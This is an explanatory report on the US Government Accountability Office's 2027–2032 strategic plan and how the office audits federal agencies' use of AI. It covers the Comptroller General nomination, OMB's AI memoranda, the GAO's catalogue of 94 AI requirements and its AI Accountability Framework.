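# The GAO's 2027–2032 strategic plan and its oversight of federal AI

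## What the GAO is and how its work begins

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, published its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032. In the plan, the GAO says it will monitor how the government uses artificial intelligence and hire AI experts, as Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. Members of Congress request nearly all of the GAO's work, so how much it audits federal AI will depend largely on them.

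### An auditor in the legislative branch

The GAO's staff of about 3,000 examine how executive agencies spend public money and whether their programs work, and they report to lawmakers of both parties. The GAO runs no government programs itself. Gene Dodaro, who led the office until December 2025, said in Nextgov's *Exit interview* that financial auditing makes up only about 10% of the work. The rest is performance auditing, which tests whether a program does what it should, so the GAO employs economists, actuaries, scientists and computer-security specialists as well as accountants. An audit of an agency's AI would normally be a performance audit.

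The GAO cannot order anyone to act. Its reports often recommend actions to an agency, but the agency may decline. Dodaro described Congress as the GAO's enforcement authority, since lawmakers can direct an agency to do what the GAO only advised.

Inspectors general also audit federal programs, but each works inside a single agency, while the GAO can compare many agencies at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that answers to the president, issues government-wide rules on how agencies use and buy AI.

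The GAO belongs to Congress, which gives it some distance from the agencies it audits but also gives those agencies an argument against it. The GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke a 1974 budget law by withholding money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. In September 2026 it found the cancellation of $810 million illegal. According to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026), the administration dismisses such opinions on the ground that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the GAO "hyper partisan". In 2025 House Republicans proposed halving the GAO's budget, but Congress kept its funding flat. The dispute is not about AI, but OMB also writes the AI rules.

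### The Comptroller General

The Comptroller General heads the GAO for a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. The president nominates a candidate and the Senate confirms them. Under a 1980 law, when the post becomes vacant, a commission of ten members of Congress is formed and must recommend at least three people to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) lists its members as the speaker of the House, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each chamber's main oversight committee.

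The process has rarely been quick. The first commission sent President Reagan eight names in 1981, and he chose Charles Bowsher. When Bowsher left in 1996, the commission could not agree, so Republicans and Democrats each sent President Clinton a list. Clinton had his own list, and David Walker's name was on all three. The Senate confirmed Walker more than two years after Bowsher's departure. Walker resigned in March 2008 and appointed Dodaro to act in his place. The commission interviewed about 20 candidates and again split along party lines, and the Senate did not confirm Dodaro until December 2010.

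Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, until then the GAO's chief operating officer, has been acting Comptroller General since, including when the strategic plan came out. A year under an acting head is ordinary for the GAO, but the nomination process that followed was unusual. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, although the commission had never met. The Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing three days later and approved him on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, with every Democrat opposed, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

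Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee, defended the shortcut by saying that in 2010 each party had submitted its own list. He is right about how that round ended, but he leaves out the two years of applications and interviews that came first, and that both Walker and Dodaro took office with support from both parties. Ueland told the committee that he would not be "a stooge". In a letter, 540 former GAO employees raised a different concern, that if one party regards the head of the GAO as partisan, it can dismiss sound evidence, however carefully the career staff gathered it. Ueland's good conduct in office would not fully resolve that concern.

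The full Senate has not yet voted on Ueland. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that a vote could come before the end of the year, and that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping Ueland out of the group vote on other nominees. Another Republican, John Curtis, has said through a spokesman that the choice may be too partisan. If the Senate confirms Ueland, a former OMB official, he will direct audits of how agencies follow OMB's rules on AI, and his term will run to late 2041, nine years past the end of the strategic plan.

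### From a request to a report

The GAO calls a single audit or study an engagement. Most engagements start with a mandate or a request. A mandate is a provision in a law, or in the committee report accompanying a bill, that directs the GAO to study something. A request comes from the leaders of a committee or subcommittee. In Dodaro (2026), *Guest Spotlight*, the former Comptroller General explains that the GAO treats requests from chairs and ranking members alike, so a party keeps its access to the auditors after losing an election.

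For example, the GAO wrote *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) for members of Congress who wanted to know how federal agencies were buying AI. The report is addressed to "congressional requesters".

Work of this kind begins with scoping, in which the team turns a broad interest into questions that evidence can answer and decides which agencies and what period to examine. In this case, the auditors followed purchases through fiscal year 2025. The team then collects evidence, typically documents, data and interviews with officials, relying where necessary on the GAO's legal right to agency records. The agencies under review then read and comment on a draft, and the GAO includes their comments in the published version. An agency can correct a mistake or record its disagreement at this stage, but it cannot veto the report.

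The GAO published the acquisitions report on 13 April 2026. Its subtitle contains the main recommendation, that agencies should collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The agencies then had to decide whether to act. When a problem is for Congress to fix, a report may instead contain a "matter for congressional consideration", usually a suggested change in the law. Many engagements end with neither. In fiscal year 2026, 59% of the GAO's new products contained recommendations.

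A report can get further attention when someone from the GAO presents it at a hearing. GAO witnesses testified 47 times in fiscal year 2026, short of the office's target of 90.

### Who decides what the GAO studies

When Dodaro joined the GAO in 1973, less than a third of its work responded to requests from Congress. He now says more than 95% comes from mandates and requests. The GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that in fiscal year 2025, 96% of the resources spent on engagements went to work that Congress had requested or mandated, and 4% went to work begun on the Comptroller General's own authority. The requests came from 90% of the full committees and about 49% of the subcommittees.

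The GAO used 3,556 full-time equivalents that year (one full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year). Even if all of them had worked on engagements, the 4 percent that the GAO chose for itself would have occupied only about 140 people, who would have had to cover defense, health care, taxes and everything else as well as AI. The GAO's strategic plan is therefore closer to a forecast of what Congress will want, and an offer to be ready for it, than to a program of audits that the GAO can carry out on its own initiative.

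The plan can still influence which audits Congress requests. The GAO decides whom it hires, and a committee is more likely to ask for an audit of an AI system if it knows that the auditors can do one. Dodaro also regularly met the chairs and ranking members who send requests to learn their priorities, and he describes the outcome as a "shared agenda" between Congress and the strategic plan. The 96% figure fits that description, but it would also fit if the GAO had suggested many of the requests itself, so it probably understates the office's influence over its own work.

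The GAO also directs attention through its High Risk List, which it publishes at the start of each new Congress. The list names the parts of government most exposed to fraud, waste and mismanagement or most in need of reform. Dodaro says a past entry on aging weather satellites got Congress to pay for new ones. As of June 2026, the list had entries for cybersecurity and for buying and running information technology, but none for AI. The next edition is due in early 2027.

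It will go to a Congress newly controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers on 3 November 2026, as Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*. From January, they will chair every committee that sends the GAO requests. Robert Garcia of California will take over House Oversight, the main oversight committee in the House. Patty Murray of Washington will probably chair Senate Appropriations. A Democrat will also replace Paul as chair of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but it will not be Gary Peters, the current ranking member, who is retiring.

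The change in majority affects mandates more than requests. Garcia and Murray could already send requests as ranking members, and the Republicans who swap places with them will keep that right. The majority has more power over mandates because it controls which bills move and what committee reports say. A mandate in a committee report does not need the president's signature, which matters when different parties control Congress and the White House. The new chairs will also decide which hearings to hold, and therefore how often the GAO's auditors testify.

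It is hard to say whether they will devote any of this to AI. The law firm K&L Gates predicts more oversight and more investigations in general in its client briefing, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). *US Rep. Garcia outlines investigative priorities as next House Oversight Chair* (Aragon, 2026) reports that Garcia's first message to administration officials was to "lawyer up". That suggests inquiries into the conduct of individuals, which could as easily crowd out slow studies of government software as prompt them.

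The election also affects the GAO's leadership. The Senate returns unconfirmed nominations to the president when a Congress ends, so if it does not vote on Ueland before then, Trump will have to submit a nomination to a Democratic Senate. Democrats would then also hold six of the ten seats on the commission established by law.

### Plans, targets and results

The GAO sets out its plans and results in three documents, of which the strategic plan appears least often. A new plan is published every four years but covers six, so each overlaps with the next. The previous plan, for 2022 to 2027, had four broad goals, divided into 20 strategic objectives, 96 performance goals and more than 300 "key efforts", which showed what the auditors intended to examine. Steve Sanford of the GAO said in Federal News Network's *A new GAO strategic plan looks at the capabilities Congress will need* (2026) that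 the office had put "a big emphasis on being clear and concise" in the 2027–2032 plan.

Each year the GAO also writes a performance plan, which accompanies its budget request to Congress and describes what the agency expects to accomplish in the coming fiscal year. After the year ends, the GAO publishes a performance and accountability report comparing its results with its targets.

The GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) covers the first year of the new strategic plan but follows the goals of the old one. It came out on 22 June, about four months before the new strategic plan, and the fiscal year began on 1 October. The new goals should first shape an annual plan in 2027, when the GAO asks for its fiscal 2028 budget.

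In November, the GAO reported that its work had produced $62.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2026, against a target of $50 billion. It also reported 1,296 "other benefits", which are improvements to programs that can't be given a dollar value. Most results of AI audits would fall into this second group, since testing a model properly or completing a list of AI systems seldom saves an agency a measurable sum. The summary table on the GAO's *Performance* page has 13 such agency-wide measures, from timeliness to staff retention, and none is specific to a subject. The GAO could meet every target in the table in a year when it audited no AI, so readers will have to check individual reports to see whether it is keeping this part of its plan.

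## What the 2027–2032 plan says about AI

The GAO's main commitment on AI in the new plan, as quoted by Will, is to "assess the use and oversight of artificial intelligence". Under that heading, it plans to evaluate AI's risks, the country's international competitiveness, and the effectiveness of AI policies and regulations. It also promises to help Congress anticipate developments in AI, to examine what AI means for national security, to track how agencies adopt new technology, and to make it easier to recruit specialists. The GAO could technically meet several of these commitments with one report each, so a lot depends on what kind of report it writes.

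### Publication and drafting

The GAO published the plan, report number GAO-27-900655, in mid-October 2026, but accounts differ by a day. In a press release of Thursday 15 October, carried by Targeted News Service, the agency said it had issued the plan "today". Will, writing the following Monday, put the release on Friday, and Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Has a Six-Year Plan to Fix Government* (2026) also gives 16 October. The GAO may have announced the plan a day before posting it.

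Either date is later than usual for the GAO. According to its list of past plans, it published the previous three in February 2014, February 2018 and March 2022, so the next was due in early 2026. The new plan starts in 2027 and overlaps with its predecessor for one year, whereas earlier plans overlapped for two. The GAO therefore worked for more than four years under the March 2022 plan, which it published eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2027–2032 plan is its first since chatbots came into general use.

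Steve Sanford, who described the plan to Federal News Network, runs the GAO's strategic planning team. He has led work on three of the agency's strategic plans, directs its Center for Strategic Foresight, and has expertise in AI, among other areas, according to the GAO's *Stephen Sanford* page. For the 2022 plan, the GAO wrote 12 papers on trends likely to affect government and society over the following 5 to 15 years, including one on science and technology in an innovation economy. The agency consulted experts inside and outside the GAO, including fellows of Sanford's center, according to its *Trends Affecting Government and Society*.

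In a backgrounder on its planning process, the GAO (2023) said that planning helps keep its whole body of work coordinated over time. By that standard, the fair way to judge the AI commitments is to look at several years of reports together and see which of the promised subjects they cover.

Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, wrote in the plan that the GAO "must be agile" as agencies rethink their work around new technology. Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead the GAO, insists that he is "not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). If the Senate confirms him, he will inherit commitments that the GAO made before his nomination.

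### Three priorities in place of four goals

Bureaucracy Times reports that the GAO organized the new plan around three priorities: giving Congress independent analysis, improving the performance and accountability of federal agencies, and strengthening the GAO's own capabilities. These replace the four goals of the 2022–2027 plan. Bureaucracy Times is a small site, but it seems to have read GAO documents carefully. Its figures for financial benefits and program improvements in fiscal year 2026 match those in the annual report the GAO published two weeks later.

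MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, listed the four old goals as well-being and financial security, national security and global interdependence, national challenges, and maximizing the GAO's value. "National challenges" was a vague label for a fairly specific aim, to "transform the federal government" (GAO, 2022). The GAO used the same headings for the last three goals in its plan for 2018 to 2023, and its *Strategic Supplements* to the plan for 2002 to 2007 already group 21 objectives under four goals, beginning with the well-being and financial security of the American people. If Bureaucracy Times is right, the GAO has given up a structure it had kept for more than 20 years.

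The new priorities group the GAO's work by purpose, whereas the old goals mostly grouped it by subject. Only the last of the old goals, on the GAO itself, has an obvious successor. This could be a sensible change for AI. Auditors might ask similar questions about testing and human review when studying AI in weapons and AI in benefits offices, but the two studies would have counted toward different goals under the old headings. However, the broad new headings make it harder for outsiders to see how the GAO divides its attention between defense and civilian agencies.

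None of the three priorities is about AI alone, so the AI passages that Will calls "goals" are probably a level or two below them, where the 2022 plan had its strategic objectives and performance goals. The GAO used verbs like "assess" for performance goals, such as one to assess how the Defense Department prepared for cyber, space and information threats.

Helping Congress anticipate trends in AI fits most naturally under the priority on independent analysis, and recruitment clearly belongs under the GAO's own capabilities. The use and oversight of AI could go under either analysis or agency performance. Government systems fit better under agency performance, while competitiveness and regulation fit better under analysis for Congress.

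The GAO's online summary of the new plan lists "the rise of artificial intelligence" first among the challenges facing Congress, ahead of fiscal pressure and threats to national security. AI's prominence in the 2022 plan is harder to judge. The GAO's short summary of that plan mentioned neither AI nor technology in general. MeriTalk's account of it concentrated on cybersecurity, which had its own strategic objective, with performance goals on a national strategy, on protecting federal systems and critical infrastructure, and on privacy. Summaries are weak evidence about a plan with more than 300 key efforts, but they do suggest what the GAO most wanted Congress to notice each time.

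The GAO was already auditing AI before the 2027–2032 plan. In 2024 testimony, it counted nearly 50 AI products since 2018, or roughly eight a year, and another 20 projects under way, including two technology assessments and a performance audit on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. These figures provide a baseline for judging whether the new plan increases the GAO's AI work.

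### The headline and the plan's own verbs

The headline of Will's article, "GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years", is a reasonable summary of the plan, but it differs from the plan on what the GAO has promised. Some of the verbs in the article come directly from the plan, while others are Will's own and may not follow the original closely.

| Subject | Verb | Whose wording |
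|---|---|---|
| Trends, opportunities and risks in science and technology, including AI | help Congress "anticipate" | the GAO's |
| Use and oversight of AI | "assess" | the GAO's |
| Federal efforts to protect the country from cyberattacks and other threats | "monitor" | the GAO's |
| National security implications of AI | focus on | Will's |
| Adoption of emerging technology | monitor | Will's |
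| Recruitment in data science, AI and cybersecurity | streamline | Will's |

Will quotes the GAO using "monitor" for security against cyberattacks and other threats, and "assess" for the use of AI. Monitoring means collecting the same information at intervals and reporting how it changes, while assessing means judging something against a standard, perhaps only once. A GAO team could monitor an agency's AI for years, reporting each time that the number of systems had grown, without finding out whether any of them worked. A team that assessed one system would have to find that out, but could then move on to another subject. The headline therefore suggests more continuous but less demanding oversight than the GAO's own word does.

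The passage is broader than the word "government" suggests in the headline that summarizes it. The GAO refers to "the use and oversight of artificial intelligence" without specifying whose use, and the same sentence goes on to mention competitiveness and regulation, which concern private companies at least as much as agencies. The GAO ordinarily audits federal programs, so it would probably examine private AI through the federal bodies that regulate, fund or buy it.

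"Hire" is the least precise word in the headline. In the article, Will describes a plan to streamline hiring in certain specialties, which is a change to the hiring process. The GAO could halve the time it takes to recruit a data scientist and still end up with fewer data scientists if Congress cut its budget or more people left than joined.

All these verbs describe what the GAO or Congress will do, and none describes a change in how agencies run their AI. That is partly unavoidable, since the GAO cannot compel agencies to act and does not choose most of its own audits. But it also makes the commitments very easy to keep, so readers need a stricter test for each one to judge whether the GAO has kept it in any useful sense.

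### Anticipating what AI will do

To help Congress "anticipate" something, the GAO has to report on it before lawmakers need to decide. This calls for foresight papers, like the trend papers of 2022, and for technology assessments, which study a technology's likely effects and set out policy options. Will reports that the GAO intends to use these assessments to explain the policy implications of new science and technology. It would be useful to check whether the GAO published on a subject before or after the main hearings and bills about it. Counting the assessments would be easy but would not show whether Congress had anticipated anything.

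A recent GAO study appears to have taken about six months. In *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, gives May 2026 as the starting date of a GAO project on AI and cybersecurity. The GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity*, which appears to be the result, on 20 November. Six months is quick for a study of this sort but a long time in AI, and a committee that asked about a new capability in May might well have had to act before the study came out.

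The GAO also began that project about five months before it published the plan. The report closely matches the plan's language on cyberattacks and AI, but it would presumably have appeared without the plan. The same will be true of many AI reports the GAO publishes in fiscal year 2027. Any influence the plan has should be easier to see from 2028 on, in subjects the GAO had not already taken up.

In the plan, the GAO also expects emerging technology to "reshape jobs and employment" and innovation, increasingly driven by AI, to affect every area of policy. Almost any change in the labor market would confirm the first forecast, so it is not much of a test of the GAO's foresight. If the GAO takes the second seriously, some of its most important findings on AI will appear in audits of Medicare or tax collection, and anyone counting the GAO's AI reports by searching for "artificial intelligence"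 in titles will miss them.

### Assessing use and oversight

Using AI is separate from overseeing its use. An agency might use AI to summarize medical research or sort applications, while other officials check on that use through rules, reviews and reporting.

The GAO already has considerable experience describing how agencies use AI. For a 2025 study of generative AI, it selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using the technology and described their current and planned uses, the possible benefits, and the difficulties they faced in managing it. Congress had asked for this description, and lawmakers need such information to supervise agencies' use of AI, but the study didn't assess how well the systems worked. To assess a system that sorts benefit claims, for example, auditors would have to decide what it should achieve, obtain records of its decisions, and measure how often it made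 mistakes and whom they affected.

A GAO report describes an agency's use of AI, rather than assessing it, if the auditors relied on interviews and on documents the agency wrote about itself. The auditors have begun to assess that use if they examined the system's results or the agency's tests of it.

A GAO assessment could find that an agency uses AI too little. The plan lists "uneven use of technology", along with skills gaps and outdated management structures, among the things that can make government inefficient. The GAO could therefore criticize an agency for still doing by hand what a comparable agency has safely automated.

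ExecutiveGov, a news site for federal contractors, reported that in September 2025 the GAO identified 94 government-wide requirements that bear on agencies' adoption of AI, and 10 executive-branch groups that supervise it. Auditors need a list like this before they can do much else, but it shows only what oversight exists. The plan refers to the "effectiveness" of policy and regulation, which is much harder to establish.

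To judge effectiveness, the GAO would need cases in which a requirement made a difference, such as an agency withdrawing a system that failed a required test or a review preventing a harm. It could also compare agencies that follow a rule closely with agencies that do not. Both methods take time, and the executive branch can rewrite its AI policies faster than auditors can evaluate them, so the GAO may sometimes finish evaluating rules after they no longer apply. Findings about effectiveness would still be the most useful to Congress, which has to decide whether to write any of these requirements into law. A report that only sorted the 94 requirements into categories would not help much with that decision.

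International competitiveness fits awkwardly with these subjects because no agency is responsible for it, so the GAO has nobody in particular to audit. The GAO's contribution so far is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, which gives analysts a framework for comparing the United States with other countries or with its own past. The framework is a step toward the commitment, but by 2032 the GAO or someone else should have used it to reach a conclusion.

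### National security

Will quotes three concerns under this heading: "adversarial use", autonomous systems, and the integrity of AI-assisted decisions. The GAO is interested in how the federal government addresses them. It would ask whether the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security has a workable response to another country's military AI, rather than estimate the strength of that AI for its own sake, as an intelligence agency might.

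The cybersecurity project is the clearest example of work on adversarial use. According to EPTA, the GAO set out to learn how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face, and which policies might help. The answers would mostly come from experts and published research, so the GAO can do this kind of study without much cooperation from any one agency.

Autonomous systems, such as drones that choose their own route or target, call for more conventional auditing. The GAO could examine whether the Defense Department tests these systems in realistic conditions, whether it bases its purchases on the results, and whether commanders follow the department's rules on human control. Examining these practices, as well as the wording of the rules, would give Congress information it can't easily get for itself.

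The integrity of AI-enabled decisions is probably the hardest of the three to audit. The phrase could cover an analyst who relies on software to pick out suspicious messages, or an officer who accepts a recommended target. Auditors would want to know whether an enemy could have tampered with the data or the model, and whether the person in charge had the time and knowledge to notice a mistake. To find out, they would have to do more than confirm that a person had approved each decision. They would have to reconstruct decisions from logs, which the agency may not have kept.

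These questions are new, but they fall in areas familiar to the GAO. Its 2018 plan had an objective on the management of the intelligence agencies, and its 2022 plan had one on military capabilities and readiness, with ten performance goals. Outsiders will have trouble judging the GAO's progress because it can't publish classified findings. If few public reports appear on autonomous weapons, the GAO could have neglected the subject, or its best work could be in documents that only cleared members of Congress and their staff may read.

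### Following adoption and investment

Will reports that the GAO plans to monitor "emerging technology adoption" and the results of federal research spending, and to evaluate how agencies buy information technology. Emerging technology includes more than AI, so the GAO could do a fair amount of this work without examining AI.

A single count of AI systems gives Congress a starting point, but showing a trend requires repeated counts made the same way. Comparing counts is difficult because an agency may report more systems after adopting new ones, changing its definition of AI, or finding systems it had missed. The GAO would have to separate these causes before it could judge how fast agencies are adopting AI. The clearest sign that it is monitoring AI would be a regular series of reports in which it asks the same agencies the same questions, rather than a yearly report on a different technology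 each time.

Purchasing is easier to evaluate because contracts leave records. After reporting on how agencies buy AI, the GAO could check a few years later whether newer contracts were any better. Research spending takes the longest to show results. An AI research grant made in 2027 may not produce anything auditors can evaluate before the plan ends in 2032.

### Recruiting specialists

As part of its commitment on staff, the GAO intends to streamline hiring in data science, AI, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, and to offer its existing employees more chances to develop AI skills. In its August 2026 AI strategy, which deals with the tools its staff use, the GAO (2026) lists the strategic plan among the sources that the strategy reflects, although the strategy came out two months before the new plan.

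If the GAO streamlines hiring, it should fill specialist posts in fewer days after advertising them. Its published measures don't include that figure, but they do include a new hire rate, the share of planned hires that the agency made. This rate fell from 89% in fiscal year 2025 to 64% in 2026, against a target of 80%. It covers all recruits, and a tight budget could lower it as easily as slow paperwork could. The GAO would need to publish separate figures for its technical specialties before anyone could judge this commitment properly.

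Training is even harder to judge from outside, because attending a course doesn't show what an auditor can do afterward. The GAO's reports should be better evidence: if their methods sections begin to describe auditors testing a model or checking its training data themselves, the agency has acquired usable skills. Will also notes that the GAO's IT unit has lost many staff, so some new technical recruits may only replace people who have left. The number of AI specialists on staff will therefore be a better guide than the number hired.

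## The rules and standards the GAO applies to federal AI

In its strategic plan, the GAO promises to assess how agencies use AI, and it needs standards to judge that use against. If nobody has set a limit on a system's mistakes, auditors can report its error rate but will struggle to show that the rate is too high. The GAO can draw on binding rules, which presidents often change, and on its own 2021 framework of good practice.

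### The four elements of a finding

Auditors usually build a finding from four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training module, defines criteria as the ideal used to judge performance, which may be what a rule requires or just what is desirable or achievable. The condition is the situation the auditors find, including how far it meets the criteria. The cause is the reason for any gap between the two, and the effect is the gap's actual or potential consequence.

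The cause matters most for the recommendation. Suppose an agency skipped a required test because no official was responsible for ordering it. If the auditors recommend only that the agency run the test, it may well skip the test on its next system too.

The GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, govern this work for federal, state and local auditors. The current revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025, so it will cover nearly every audit under the new plan. The GAO's guidance *Conducting the Engagement* says auditors may use a program's stated purpose and goals as criteria, or develop others, which is useful for AI because the rules seldom contain numbers.

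Auditors also need evidence of the condition. The GAO divides evidence into people's statements, documents and data, and auditors' own observations.

### The 94 requirements

The GAO's 2025 catalogue of 94 government-wide AI requirements is a convenient list of possible audit criteria. The GAO began compiling it in November 2024 on the Comptroller General's own authority. The auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. They kept the requirements that were current in July 2025 and applied to, or had implications for, the whole government. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors and did not comment on the draft.

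The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue and update guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of the AI laws Congress had passed by then prohibited any use of AI or created broad powers to regulate it.

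All six executive orders are President Trump's, two from his first term and four from 2025. One of the later orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", says that the large language models agencies buy must put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first. (Large language models are the technology behind chatbots.)

OMB is responsible for 15 of the 94 requirements. The Commerce Department and an advisory committee it oversees have ten, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and a committee it leads have nine, and the president's executive office as a whole has one. The other 59 fall to the General Services Administration (which handles much of the government's purchasing), the National Science Foundation, and agencies in general.

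Some of these requirements would be much easier to audit than others. An auditor could quickly check whether an agency has a chief AI officer, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" AI research. One requires a White House committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists. The GAO listed that requirement because the order behind it remains in effect.

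The GAO also described ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing AI or advising on it. Seven are the Office of Science and Technology Policy itself and bodies connected with it:

- the National Science and Technology Council
- the council's Select Committee on AI
- its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI
- its Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise
- an interagency working group on AI research
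- the National AI Initiative Office.

The other three are the General Services Administration's AI Center of Excellence, the National AI Advisory Committee (whose members come from outside government), and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Their listed duties are mostly to coordinate research, share knowledge and give advice. None is responsible for testing whether a particular agency's system works. OMB, which writes the rules, is not one of the ten.

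### OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI

OMB issued its two main AI memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers executive agencies' use of AI, including that of independent regulators. It excludes AI in national security systems, and the Defense Department has its own Responsible AI rules.

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, and the largest had 180 days to write a public AI strategy. The chief AI officer must promote AI within the agency and oversee its compliance with the memorandum. An official fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk called these officers "change agents and AI advocates". If an AI system breaks the rules, auditors may therefore have to question the same official who promotes AI at the agency.

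The strictest demands apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) lists access to housing, insurance, credit and employment among the areas covered. For these uses, agencies must:

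- test the system before deploying it
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- build in fail-safes
- let affected people appeal
- collect feedback from users.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the system. They can waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. They must report waivers to OMB. The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that they must also publish them with a justification.

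When the deadline passed, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was then using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, in law enforcement operations.

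NASA said its one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it was still developing a way to monitor the system and had not finished an independent review. An auditor would normally give the inventory more weight than NASA's statement.

Few agencies have used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not classify as high-impact. Agencies can avoid the requirements more simply by deciding that a use is not high-impact after all, as the Energy Department did with two Microsoft Copilot products. That may well be right for office assistants, but auditors should check such decisions as carefully as they check waivers. They can use M-25-21 as a criterion, since it requires each agency to have a process for deciding which uses are high-impact and documenting its reasons.

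The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI, and agencies had to apply it to their AI contracts by 30 September 2025. M-25-21 also has advice on purchasing, such as keeping the government's rights over its data and testing products in real conditions, but most of it is worded as "should" rather than "must". The GAO could use such advice as a criterion for good practice, but could not report that an agency broke a rule by ignoring it.

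### When an administration withdraws a rule

The GAO's catalogue shows how quickly criteria can disappear. When the auditors started work, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, with more than 100 requirements for agencies. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, less than three months after they started. In April, OMB replaced both memoranda it had issued under Biden. The 94 include nothing from the order or those memoranda. An audit of compliance with the order, begun at the same time as the catalogue, would have reported on requirements that no longer applied.

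A GAO report that an agency broke a rule while it was in force is still useful after the rule has been replaced, because the finding remains true and the effect on the public may continue. But recommending that the agency comply with the old rule would be pointless, and officials could reasonably decline. The auditors would have to use another criterion, such as a law, the replacement rule or the agency's own policy.

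Laws are the safest standards for the GAO to apply because they can outlast a president's guidance. In December 2023, the GAO reported that OMB had not issued required guidance on AI, so agencies could not plan how to follow it. OMB issued guidance in March 2024 and replaced it about a year later, after the presidency had changed. The AI in Government Act still required OMB to issue guidance, so the GAO could continue to hold it to that duty. But anyone checking an agency's plans would have had to compare them with the new guidance.

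Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that M-25-21 kept many of the earlier risk-management practices. A finding that an agency had failed to test a system would therefore often still have applied under the new memorandum. The main exception would be a system that the memorandum no longer covered. The Biden-era rules had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the single high-impact category that replaced them as narrower.

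By law, OMB must next update its guidance by 3 April 2027, and then every two years until 2037. Three updates are due before the end of 2031, though they could be minor.

### The AI Accountability Framework

These changes do not apply to the GAO's own framework, which is not binding on agencies. The GAO published it in June 2021 after a forum with 23 experts, 34 interviews and a review of 68 publications, and included a practice only if at least two independent sources considered it important. The 31 practices fall into four parts, each with questions for auditors to ask and evidence for them to collect.

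| Part | Practices | A typical question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Are the system's goals specific and measurable? | Strategic plans, organization charts, risk plans |
| Data | 8 | Do the data represent the people the system serves? | Records of where data came from, samples of training data |
| Performance | 9 | Does the system work equally well for different groups? | Test results, code, the model's outputs |
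| Monitoring | 5 | How much change in the data or the model is acceptable? | Monitoring plans, logs of changes and corrections |

Governance covers both the system and the organization around it. An agency should define the system's goals, decide who is responsible for it, recruit people with suitable skills, consult those it affects, and plan for risks specific to AI. It should also write technical specifications, comply with the law, and tell outsiders what the system can and cannot do. Auditors start with documents but should also check that the documents match what the agency does. One forum participant suggested reading an oversight board's minutes to see whether the board actually meets.

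Auditors ask where the training data came from, whether they are accurate and complete, and why the agency chose particular variables. They also check that the agency kept its training data separate from its test data. If the two overlap, a model can do well in tests because it was trained on the same cases, then perform badly on new ones. The GAO advises auditors to run their own statistical analysis on samples of the training data, which takes far more skill than reading an agency's description of the data.

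Performance is about whether each component, and then the whole system, works as intended. Auditors can run test cases through the model to see whether they get the results the agency reported. They should also ask whether the agency measured the right thing. The GAO cites a health care model that was meant to find patients who needed extra help but used past spending as a proxy for need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model underestimated how much help they needed.

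This part also covers human supervision. A person may make every decision with advice from the AI, watch the system and intervene when necessary, or have no role once it is running. The GAO suggests closer supervision where mistakes would have serious consequences, for example for people's civil rights.

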